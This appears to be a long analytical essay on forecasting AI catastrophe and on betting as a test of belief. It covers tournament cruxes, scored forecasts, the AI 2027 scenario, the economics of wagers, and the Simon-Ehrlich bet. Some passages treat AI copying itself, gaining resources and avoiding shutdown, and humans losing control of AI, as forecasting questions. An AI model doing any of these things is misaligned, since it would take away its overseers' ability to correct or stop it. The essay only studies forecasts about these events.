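The debate caused little of the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after GPT-4's release. One participant cut an estimate from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave for its own view. The sceptics stressed how many separate things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill people in every remote place, and how little real-world evidence supports the theory. The concerned replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and that nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people.

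The gap remained when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, a question whose answer doesn't depend on whether a few people survive in remote places. The medians were 32% and 1%.

### How the study ranked its questions

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Calls and forum discussions produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each question. The researchers then developed four questions that received about an hour each.

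For every question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the estimate for a no from these. One of their examples is Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put catastrophe at 28% if it did. For her numbers to be consistent, her estimate after a no must be

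(20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%.

The value of the question to Alice is the amount of uncertainty she can expect it to remove. The uncertainty in a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Her uncertainty at 20% is 0.722 bits. A yes would move her closer to 50% and raise it to 0.855 bits, while a no would lower it to 0.627. The average is 0.707 bits, weighted by the 35% and 65% probabilities she gives to yes and no. The question would therefore remove an average of 0.015 bits, or about 2% of her uncertainty. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

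Two per cent is low, but it is close to what the concerned group's best questions for 2030 achieved. The table gives each group's median for selected questions.

| Question, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Uncertainty removed: concerned | Uncertainty removed: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
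| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Lethal technologies advance | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
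| The economy grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% |

Each group would learn most by 2030 from seeing people it trusts change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would reflect surprising new information, not because participants follow the crowd. Either way, it makes a poor subject for a bet, since the result would depend on other people's judgment of the same question.

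On the mathematics question, the sceptics thought a yes was twice as likely as the concerned did, and AI has since solved several famous problems. But people who already expect impressive AI and still see little danger will not be alarmed when it arrives. The median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

The zeros for American growth count against the hope that economic bets will settle the argument about danger. But for the concerned, the most informative question on the list was whether growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2070, though the sceptics would have learned almost nothing from the answer. One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate of the risk to "maybe 25%" after such a year, because humanity would have survived the arrival of very powerful AI.

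### Five per cent of the gap

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer, so the researchers also measured how far each answer would reduce the disagreement between pairs of participants. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of just over 5%.

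This question was the best because each side could learn from the answer. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would sway them, and a yes would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1%. A no would slightly reassure the concerned group, since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. But whatever the answer, the two groups' medians would remain more than 22 percentage points apart.

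This is partly because a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot expect to be much more worried later. A 10% chance of raising their estimate to 1% would account for the whole 0.1%, so their estimate would have to fall to zero in every other case. If the chance were any larger, their current estimate should already be above 0.1%.

The time remaining also matters, since things could still go wrong in the 70 years after 2030. And some questions may mean different things to each side. For example, a worried person may picture an AI that resists shutdown as defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory test that only technically meets the definition.

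The study did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so a combination of questions might close more of the gap than the best single one. Its 22 participants were chosen for their disagreement and cannot represent everyone who disagrees about AI. But they were well informed, were paid to look for such questions, and had moderators to help. If the best of 250 ideas closes a twentieth of the gap, it is less surprising that Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet in a few evenings on Discord.

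The groups' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both groups were about 90% sure that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

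The label "sceptic" therefore covers people who expect AI to become very powerful and perhaps very harmful, but slowly. Several objected to being treated as unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, and the difference in bits.

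| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Credit to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The four questions are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models affected all their results. If they were independent, the results would give 6 bits of evidence, or odds of about 65 to 1, that the experts understood AI progress better. The actual evidence is probably closer to what one or two good questions would give.

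Christiano lost one bit on the olympiad forecast, but his 8% probability of a gold medal was almost the same as the experts' 8.6% and more than three times the superforecasters' figure. The median superforecaster expected the first gold in 2035.

The tournament also covered subjects other than AI, and across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts' belief in rapid progress helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

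Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules tend to do well on these. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

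The institute found no significant relationship between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. More questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

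### How the "AI 2027" scenario is doing

Some people register predictions by publishing a detailed story. The best known is "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent within 2027. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the 2021 story a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years since.

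In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, where the scenario had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025.

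The overall score depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category, even though it gives them a lower score, and published their spreadsheet. Their grade for how much AI speeds up programmers is probably the most disputable. AI Futures Project (2026) explains that a METR study, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, came out after the scenario. The scenario had therefore started from too high an estimate, so the grade may understate how much AI improved during the year.

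At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. So far the scenario looks too fast by a year or two, a modest error compared with the sceptics' estimate of 2450. But the grades cover only the scenario's ordinary early chapters, and an AI could match its benchmark scores exactly without ever turning against anyone.

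A story is also harder to score than a set of odds, because it gives no probabilities. Taylor Gordon Lunt complains that the mathematics in the supporting research obscures guesswork. In one step, the forecasters estimate how long it would take to get from an AI that codes better than any human to one that does research better than any human. They divide the possibilities into four cases and give each a probability between 15% and 30% and a length of zero, two or five years. Lunt sees no reason why these numbers should be right, and suspects that people who know very little spread their probability evenly.

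In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) registered a rival list of predictions in advance so that being right at Christmas 2027 would count. Lunt predicts that by then AI will not be meaningfully improving itself, will not outperform most programmers, and will make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The proofs of 2026 already make the last of these hard to defend. Other predictions, such as "nothing particularly scary happens", would be hard to judge. Lunt is sceptical about AI capabilities but still expects AI to become a major problem eventually, so a quiet 2027 would not show that the optimists are right about the danger.

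In 2025 the AI 2027 team published a joint statement of common ground with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread through society gradually. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, so scores on those benchmarks can't show which side is right.

Outsiders have graded other forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grading themselves.

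### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who had tried to help Christiano and Yudkowsky find a bet, registered forecasts for 2025 and 2026. For 2025 she answered a public survey run by Sage, whose staff also judged the outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the kind of worldview behind "AI 2027". Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. She forecast that the leading companies would be earning $17 billion a year by December 2025, but Sage put the figure at $30.5 billion.

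For 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. She checked them on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models. Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, gives these verdicts:

| Field | At about 80% | By August | At about 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not done |
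| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | A crude two-hour visual novel | Probably | An excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

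Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the olympiad, which settled whether AI could solve its hardest problem. The result came a year too late to count against Christiano, who had given AI a less than 4% chance of solving an olympiad's hardest problem by the end of 2025.

Cotra's prediction about the journal paper seemed clear but proved difficult to judge. She first announced that she had been wrong, because AI had found and formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions. Readers objected that AI still could not explain its research well enough to write the paper. Cotra concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

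Cotra thought AI was completing the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her odds still look reasonable, since she expected about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones, and by August there had been perhaps three and one. She has also warned against reading too much into the speed, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI. The same bias probably affects every bet and tournament that needs a clear list of tasks.

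In January 2026 she also gave probabilities for more extreme events by the end of the year: 10% that AI would almost fully automate AI research, and 0.5% that humans would irreversibly lose control of some AI systems. Planned Obsolescence presents the second figure partly as an answer to people who count every year humanity survives as a defeat for the pessimists. If 2026 ends without such a loss of control, someone who gave it a 0% chance will beat her log score by log₂(1 ÷ 0.995), or about 0.007 bits.

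## Why most proposed bets never form

A tournament can collect forecasts from people who would never find an opponent, but a bet needs two people who both expect to gain from it. Suppose one person gives an event probability q and another gives it a lower probability p. The first stakes a on the event happening, the second stakes b against it, and the winner takes the whole pot, S = a + b. The first expects to gain qS − a, and the second expects to gain (1 − p)S − b. Together they expect to gain

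qS + (1 − p)S − (a + b) = (q − p)S.

The odds decide only how they share this sum.

On the olympiad question, Christiano gave a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. With a pot of $100, their combined expected gain, using each man's own probability, would have been (0.16 − 0.08) × $100 = $8. If Yudkowsky had staked $12 and Christiano $88, each would have expected to gain $4.

A bet forms only if the joint gain exceeds its costs. If two people each spend ten hours agreeing on terms, and value their time at $100 an hour, an eight-point gap between their probabilities covers the cost only when the pot is at least $25,000. If they hand over a combined $100 in stakes for four years, when they could have earned 5% a year on it, they give up $21.55 in interest to gain $8. If they instead keep their money until the bet is settled, and each sees a 10% chance that the other won't pay, the joint gain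 falls by about $2.50. A bigger pot can justify the hours of drafting, but the lost interest and the risk of default grow with it. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided both problems by staking only credit for being right.

### No disagreement until the end

If two people expect the same of every year before a catastrophe, they assign the same probability to anything they could both live to see settled, which leaves them nothing to bet on. This was the main obstacle for Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, someone could be nearly certain of doom without making unusual predictions about the years before it, though some critics find this suspicious.

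Cowen doubts that most pessimists expect so little warning. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he answers the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers argues that betting against the stock market would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen suggests that worried people keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. Options that pay only after a severe crash are cheap, and Cowen thinks many or most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the owner could cash them in.

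Suppose such an option costs $1 and pays $50 if the market crashes within a year, so it breaks even at a 2% chance of a crash. A pessimist who gives 1.5% to an ordinary crash and another 1% to a visible AI disaster should buy it. Someone who gives the same 1.5% to an ordinary crash but expects AI to kill everyone during a boom should not buy it, however likely they think doom is.

Cowen suspects that few worriers buy these options because they sense, deep down, that AI won't be so bad. That is a fair challenge to pessimists who predict smaller disasters first. It is much weaker against Chivers, whose stated view gives him little reason to expect a crash he could profit from.

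### Terms that could reward the wrong side

People who do disagree about the next few years may still distrust the measure used to settle a bet. In February 2026 deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay normal for three years. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real GDP must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level.

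GDP could therefore grow by 30% in three years, or about 9% a year, and deBoer would still win, although one trader pointed out that such growth would be extraordinary for a developed economy. But Alexander could win without any upheaval, because deBoer would lose if a single occupational category in the official labor statistics lost half its jobs. DeBoer didn't say how broad a category had to be. Under a narrow reading, Alexander could win if AI replaced half of the country's interpreters and translators.

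In a comment on Kling's post about the offer, deBoer said he had found it hard to set thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't cross. One such disaster had pushed unemployment to 15% only about five years earlier. But thresholds loose enough to allow for another would also allow for a great deal of disruption by AI.

Traders gave deBoer about a 60% chance of meeting all the conditions. That figure would be right if each of the 17 conditions had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the others, since 0.97¹⁷ is about 0.60. But one trader thought that only the condition about occupations might have more than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If that trader was right, the 60% mostly reflects uncertainty about the occupations condition, which is ambiguous.

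The bettors could fix that clause by counting only occupations with at least a million workers. They could also give judges wide discretion, as Marcus and Brundage did, but then anyone who distrusts the measure has to trust the judges.

Alexander did not accept. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, Alexander proposed ten years instead of three, and the two had settled nothing by 18 February. DeBoer saw this as a typical retreat from an extravagant claim, but a longer term can also be an honest statement of belief. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but expected many or all of his conditions to fail within six or eight. Someone with those views should decline the three-year bet and accept the ten-year one. DeBoer was also reacting to Anthropic chief executive Dario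 Amodei's forecasts of rapid job losses, which Alexander had no duty to defend.

### Waiting and trusting

Forgone interest on the stakes can rule out a long bet even when the two sides disagree as much as possible. The stakes in Caplan's bet with Karnofsky total $6,000. If the two had left that sum in an account paying nothing for 20 years, they would have given up about $9,900 in interest at 5% a year, more than the whole pot. At that rate, no bet that locks up cash for more than about 14 years is worthwhile for both sides, even if each is certain of winning.

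A private bet is also hard to leave, whereas a position in a market can be sold. After Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) bet on whether the AI market would crash, Remmelt lowered his estimated chance of winning to one in four, then to about one in eight. By those odds he expected to lose money, but he said he was sticking to the commitment.

When a bet takes a long time to settle, both sides usually keep their money and trust the loser to pay. Colbourn found that this arrangement has limits between strangers. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, he said he had offered to bet up to $250,000 on doom and could sell a rental house to cover a loss. Several readers wanted to bet against him, one of them for a six-figure sum. He put the chance of doom at about 60%, and they presumably put it far lower, so their combined expected gain would have been large.

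But he said that guaranteeing his payment was proving quite difficult. Escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes, would tie up his funds and require an agent both sides trusted. He preferred to hold cryptocurrency, and an automated contract would need far more of it than he owed, in case its price collapsed. He thought donations made trust easier. Grilo said Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more confident of repayment.

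Colbourn was also choosy about his opponents. Most offers came from effective altruists, who often share some of his concern. He wanted to bet against an "e/acc", a supporter of faster AI development, because beating someone who dismissed the danger entirely would send a stronger message.

### Refusing on principle

Some people don't want to bet at any odds. Mark Bahner, a reader of Caplan (2017), wrote that he probably wouldn't bet on doom even after AI had killed its first million people, because it would be "too depressing". Others see being expected to bet as a custom of professional traders that makes little sense for people who don't gamble for a living. Yudkowsky has objected to naming a year when AGI will arrive. He worried that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that thinking about such dates was bad for people's mental health.

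Registering a prediction without staking money avoids the objection to gambling, but not Yudkowsky's objection to predicting dates. He could still forecast which of two events will come first, as he and Christiano nearly did with the Riemann hypothesis and rapid economic growth. Bahner's reluctance is harder to overcome, because forecasting mass death is depressing even when no money is at stake.

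### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has publicly offered to bet Musk three times, and Musk has never replied. Marcus made the first offer on 31 May 2022, just after Musk said of 2029, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Marcus offered to bet $100,000 on the five tasks he later drew on for his bet with Brundage.

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology author, matched the stake and that other backers soon brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website, next to an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. The organisers of an AI conference offered to stage a debate. Musk had written terms, funded opponents and a neutral host, but a week later he still hadn't responded.

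The second offer came in April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would surpass any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against him. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that he challenged the forecast on X and that the investor Damion Hankejh offered "moments later" to raise the bet to $10 million. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about it and got no reply.

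Marcus made the third offer, of another $1 million, after Musk posted on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus wrote on 2 September that Musk had not responded to this one either.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) accused him of cowardice. But one would expect Musk's silence whether or not he believed his forecasts. In 2024 a reader of Marcus's blog opened a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and 93%, including Marcus, thought he would not.

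For illustration, suppose Musk would ignore such an offer 90% of the time if he believed his forecast and 99% of the time if he didn't. His silence then favors disbelief by a ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is only 0.14 bits of evidence. Three silences would give about 0.4 bits if they were independent, but they probably aren't, since the same habits could explain all of them.

Musk had little financial reason to answer. Wadhwa and Marcus conceded that $500,000 was "chump change" for him, though it was real money to them. For someone with $200 billion, that is proportionally the same as 25 cents for someone with $100,000, and Hankejh's $10 million is the same as $5. Even if critics pool their money, they are unlikely to raise a sum that Musk would notice, so only his reputation could make the bet matter to him. Accepting would have given a critic more attention and created a date on which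 Musk might have to concede.

The terms also mattered. Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the 2024 bet in Musk's place either, because a single exception would have lost it. Musk could sensibly have refused the bet even if he believed a looser version of his forecast.

Musk does not seem to object to betting. In *Elon Musk bet me $1 million the U.S. would not see 35,000*, Nolan (2025) reports the podcaster Sam Harris's claim that Musk once bet him $1 million on the number of Covid-19 cases in the United States. Harris says Musk turned on him when the count passed the threshold. If Harris's account is accurate, a principled dislike of betting doesn't explain Musk's silence, but the account also suggests that an opponent might have had trouble getting him to concede.

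Musk's record is better evidence about his forecasts than his silence. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) recounts that when he was asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year". By the end of 2025 he was saying his company might reach it as soon as 2026. Because he had never agreed to terms, he could move the date without conceding anything.

Elon Musk's critics can bet against his promises without his taking part. *The Musk Credibility Market* (2026) quotes an NBC report that some people have made tens of thousands of dollars on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by betting that his plans, such as a robotaxi service in California, would fall short. These markets test his promises, but they don't show whether he believes them, because strangers take the other side of the bets.

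### One taker in nine years

Caplan reports that only Colbourn has accepted Yudkowsky's terms since 2017. This may be because pessimists don't believe what they say, or because the terms are poor even for those who do.

The joint-gain formula helps to separate bets that fail because the disagreement is too small from bets that fail because of the price. In a prepaid bet, the repayment counts as the pot. Caplan puts the chance of doom at roughly zero, so he and a pessimist who puts it at 30% could together expect to gain about 0.3 × $500 = $150 from a $500 repayment, ignoring interest. But if Caplan pays $250 upfront, as he did with Colbourn, the pessimist expects to repay 0.7 × $500 = $350 and so to lose $100, while Caplan expects to gain $250. The disagreement is large enough for a bet, but at this price Caplan's expected gain is larger than the joint gain.

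With interest at 5% a year, this pessimist should accept any upfront payment above about $292, and Caplan would earn more than he would from savings by paying anything below about $417. At $350, both would gain, and Caplan would earn about 10% a year after inflation. He could test the first explanation by advertising that price. If people who publicly put the chance of doom before 2030 at 30% still refused, that would strengthen the case against their sincerity.

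The 2017 terms were more favorable to pessimists, but the sums were tiny. Someone who gave doom by 2030 a 20% chance, and could earn 5% on their money, would have expected to gain about $15. That is little reward for announcing a bet in public and remembering to settle it 13 years later. One of Caplan's readers, Silas Barta, complained that such trivial sums are a poor signal of sincerity.

The people who do bet are also unusual. A commenter on Grilo's post expected never to make a bet in an open marketplace, because people with more extreme views on either side would rather bet with each other. This is consistent with the formula, which gives someone who puts doom at zero and someone at 60% three times the joint gain of the same person betting with someone at 20%. Moderate pessimists may therefore be nearly absent from the list of bettors, even if they are common among people who worry about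 AI. Colbourn also wanted publicity for his cause, a motive most pessimists lack. Caplan's count includes only his own opponents, so it omits Colbourn's earlier bet with Grilo.

The second explanation can therefore account for most of the missing bets. The first remains plausible for people who say they are nearly certain of doom within a few years. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90% should expect to gain about $208 from Caplan's current terms, and could ask for a larger stake. But even such a person may have cheaper ways to borrow, or may not want to spend time on a wager.

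### Better designs

One solution is to bet on a basket of questions, like the one Cotra proposed in 2021. In the earlier example of ten independent trends, the two sides put the chance of any one trend breaking at 10% and 25%, so a $100 pot on one trend would have a joint gain of $15. They put the chance of at least three breaking at 7% and 47%, so the same pot on that outcome would have a joint gain of $40. Ten separate $10 bets would spread the risk but leave the joint gain at $15, and the bettors would have to agree on ten sets of terms. Either way, somebody has to define ten trends, and a basket doesn't help if the two sides don't already disagree about them.

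Judges and escrow reduce the risk of disputes and default, but escrow can cost more than it saves. In the 2026 bet on American growth, Moll and the other parties put $300,000 at stake. If one side gave rapid growth a 30% chance and the other 10%, their combined expected gain, by their own estimates, would be $60,000. Leaving the stakes idle in escrow for seven and a half years would cost about $130,000 in interest at 5%. They used no escrow, so the loser of each of the three wagers will pay the winner directly. They linked the payments to inflation and agreed to find a neutral arbiter only if the result is unclear. Putting off the choice of arbiter saved them time in August 2026, but the choice may be harder once both sides know whom each candidate would favor.

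An escrow account could invest the stakes in shares, which would make up for most of the lost interest. The bettors still couldn't withdraw their money in an emergency, and a pessimist who expects to die before the deadline would gain nothing from the returns.

Some play-money prediction sites deal with the wait by lending traders their stakes back without interest, so a trader can hold a position until 2030 and use the same funds elsewhere. The site can do this because it creates the currency. A lender of real money would want interest and would risk default. The loans also don't help anyone collect after the end of the world, so the price of a contract on that outcome would still understate the probability traders assign to it.

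A more inventive proposal is for pessimists to bet that governments will adopt policies that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centers. If the policy passes, the pessimists win money they expect to live to spend, and if it fails, they lose money they expect to have less use for.

This can produce a bet even when both sides agree about politics. Suppose both give a moratorium a 10% chance. The pessimist expects to survive with probability 90% if it passes and 50% if it fails, and values money only if they survive. They should pay up to

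(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.167,

or 16.7 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. An optimist who expects to survive in either case should sell it for anything above 10 cents.

The example depends on money keeping its value after good news. If a moratorium eventually led to safe AI and great abundance, the winnings might matter little. A pessimist who wants to spend the money on reducing the danger may value it most when a policy barely passes or barely fails and more work could change the outcome. A government might also impose a moratorium only after a frightening accident, in which case the moratorium could be a sign of greater danger.

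A bet that an AI moratorium will pass gives whoever sold the contract a financial reason to block the moratorium. It also ties up money the pessimist could have spent on campaigning. And an observer who sees someone pay 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes can't tell whether the buyer fears AI or just thinks the moratorium has a 15% chance of passing.

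## What a settled bet is evidence for

A settled bet is weaker evidence for the winner's whole outlook than people often assume. Yudkowsky won the olympiad bet, but this supports his view of AI risk over Christiano's only if three conditions hold. His forecast must have made the result more likely than Christiano's did, each man's forecast must follow from his theory, and a theory of danger must make a difference to what one predicts on the question.

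### From a result to a change of mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer thought Christiano three times as likely as Yudkowsky to have the right theory. The gold medal was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so the odds in Christiano's favor fall from 3:1 to 3:2. The observer should still favor Christiano, with a probability of 60%.

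Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold. A commenter found this far too strong and proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05, which is 0.07 bits of evidence instead of one. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared what each man had come up with in a few hours, while the real question was whose model of AI was right.

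The rule requires the probability that each theory implies, but the two men gave only their own probabilities. Suppose that after a month of studying the field, someone with Christiano's theory would have said 12% and someone with Yudkowsky's would have said 14%. The likelihood ratio would then be 14/12, and the gold would provide only 0.2 bits of evidence.

Other people also gave the medal a high probability, but for different reasons. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for what he thought were different reasons, and believed most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would give a figure above 16%. Another said 30% but, when asked why, could explain it only as an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. That forecast scored log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.16), or 0.9 bits, better than Yudkowsky's. The medal is therefore evidence for the view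 that AI would get good at mathematics quickly, whether or not the people who held it share Yudkowsky's theory.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the choice of decade

A theory about the long run may imply very little about a particular ten-year period. The 1980 wager between Simon and Ehrlich is the best-studied example. Ehrlich thought a growing population would exhaust the world's resources and drive up prices. Simon expected people to respond to high prices by finding new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich chose a basket of five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), with a notional $200 of each. The loser would pay the change in the basket's value between 1980 and September 1990, adjusted for inflation. The real prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

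Simon's admirers have treated the result as proof that resources are not running out. Several researchers have since asked who would have won if the bet had started in another year.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for him, while 1998 to 2008 was the best. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, replied by measuring prices in hours of blue-collar work. They also left out years when the United States was at war, because the original contract would have cancelled the bet in wartime. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looks at each metal separately.

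| Study | Measure of price | Periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Dollars, after inflation | 99 | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data | Dollars, after inflation, each metal separately | Each decade since 1900 | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Hours of work | 73 | 69.9% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. The period starting in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1981, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades, and Ehrlich's 61.6% is about as informative as six heads in ten coin tosses. Pricing metals in hours of work favors Simon, because wages have risen enormously since 1900. It measures whether workers can afford more metal, which is slightly different from whether metal is getting scarcer. Leaving out the War on Terror probably helps him too,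 since it removes part of the commodity boom that followed China's industrialization.

The choice of metals also matters. Emmett and Grabowski (2022) conclude in *Better lucky than good* that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully. Kirchner (2025) finds in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would also have won over the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities.

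If Simon was right and metal prices have no long-run trend, he should win about half of all ten-year bets. If Ehrlich's theory gave Simon a 20% chance, Simon's win provides log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or 1.3 bits, of evidence for Simon's view. If the theory allowed for a temporary slump and gave him a 40% chance, the win provides 0.3 bits. The long-run price record supports Simon much better than the bet does. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, yet the metals' prices after inflation have changed little overall.

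The olympiad bet depended on its dates in the same way. If it had ended in 2024, when AI fell one point short of gold, Christiano would have won, even though the technology would have been the same.

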